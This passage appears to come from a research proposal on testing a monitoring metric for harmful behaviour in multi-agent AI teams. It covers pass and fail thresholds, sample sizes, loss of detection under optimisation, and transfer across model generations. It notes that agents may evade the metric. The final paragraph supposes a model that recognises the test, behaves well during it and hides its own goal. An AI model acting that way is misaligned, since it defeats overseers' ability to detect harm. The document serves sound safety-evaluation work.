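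Suppose the metric catches 80% of harmful runs at first, 75% after the selection of designs, 50% after training and 15% when teams are trying to evade it. A company could use such a metric to compare designs, but shouldn't use it in training or rely on it against agents that know about it. At a false alarm rate of 10%, catching 15% of harmful runs is hardly better than flagging runs at random.

### Criteria for success and failure

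The researchers should publish the criteria before the final test, because otherwise almost any result could look like a partial success. In the earlier example, where a pause counts as a loss of 5 units and harm as a loss of 100, an alarm with a 10% false alarm rate has to catch about 26% of harmful runs to be worth using. The metric passes the forecasting test if its false alarm rate is at most 10% and the whole 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful runs it catches is above 26%, and it fails if the whole interval is below 26%.

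With 30 harmful runs, the metric would pass if it flagged at least 14 of them and fail if it flagged two or fewer. A useless metric that flagged 10% of runs at random would flag three on average, so a test of this size would often be inconclusive. This is another reason to aim for 110 harmful runs.

| Result | Verdict | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on new models and tasks, beats every baseline, predicts the effects of interventions and survives optimisation | Success | Monitoring similar systems and choosing between designs |
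| Passes, but changing the metric doesn't change the harm | Partial success | Deciding which teams to inspect, but not redesigning them to improve the score |
| Passes only on the models used in development | Partial success | Monitoring those models, with a new test for each release |
| Passes, but a baseline does as well | Partial success | Using whichever is cheaper |
| Passes until agents are optimised against it | Partial success | Monitoring, with the metric kept out of training and design |
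| Fails with enough harmful runs | Failure | Dropping the metric as a warning of this behaviour |
| Too few harmful runs, or an interval that includes 26% | Inconclusive | Nothing until there are more data |

A success or a failure would apply only to this metric and this behaviour.

The thresholds depend on the invented costs, and a company facing worse harms should choose different thresholds. If harm cost 1,000 units instead of 100, pausing every deployment would cost less than never pausing. The metric would then have to identify teams that could safely be left running, which requires it to miss very few harmful runs.

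### Whether the results would apply to future agents

A sceptic could still object, with good support, that future agents will be too different for the results to matter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers do not currently train language-model agents to handle strategic interactions with competing or hostile agents. Tilli expects the tendencies of current models to come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless, so those tendencies probably reveal little about agents trained for other purposes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last.

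These are strong reasons not to certify a future system with old results, but weaker reasons not to run the experiment, because much of its value lies in the procedure. Once the tasks, scoring programs and analysis exist, testing a new model mostly takes computing time. Tilli also argues against waiting for more strategic agents, and suggests tracking how agents' properties change as they become more goal-directed and harder to exploit.

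The researchers can also test the objection that nothing carries over from one generation of models to the next. They could fix the rule using models from 2025, then apply it unchanged to each later generation. If the metric caught 80%, 78% and 79% of harmful runs in three successive generations, the objection would look doubtful. If it caught 80%, 55% and 30%, the objection would hold for this metric, and the company would know roughly how quickly its evidence goes out of date.

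Even a steady record could end abruptly if a new model learned to recognise the experiment and behave well during it. Groups with assigned aims provide a partial check, because researchers know that some of them should be causing harm. If those groups suddenly stopped concealing failures, the researchers would have reason to doubt the test before trusting the model. But a model could follow its assigned aim and still hide one of its own, and no version of this design would reliably detect that.
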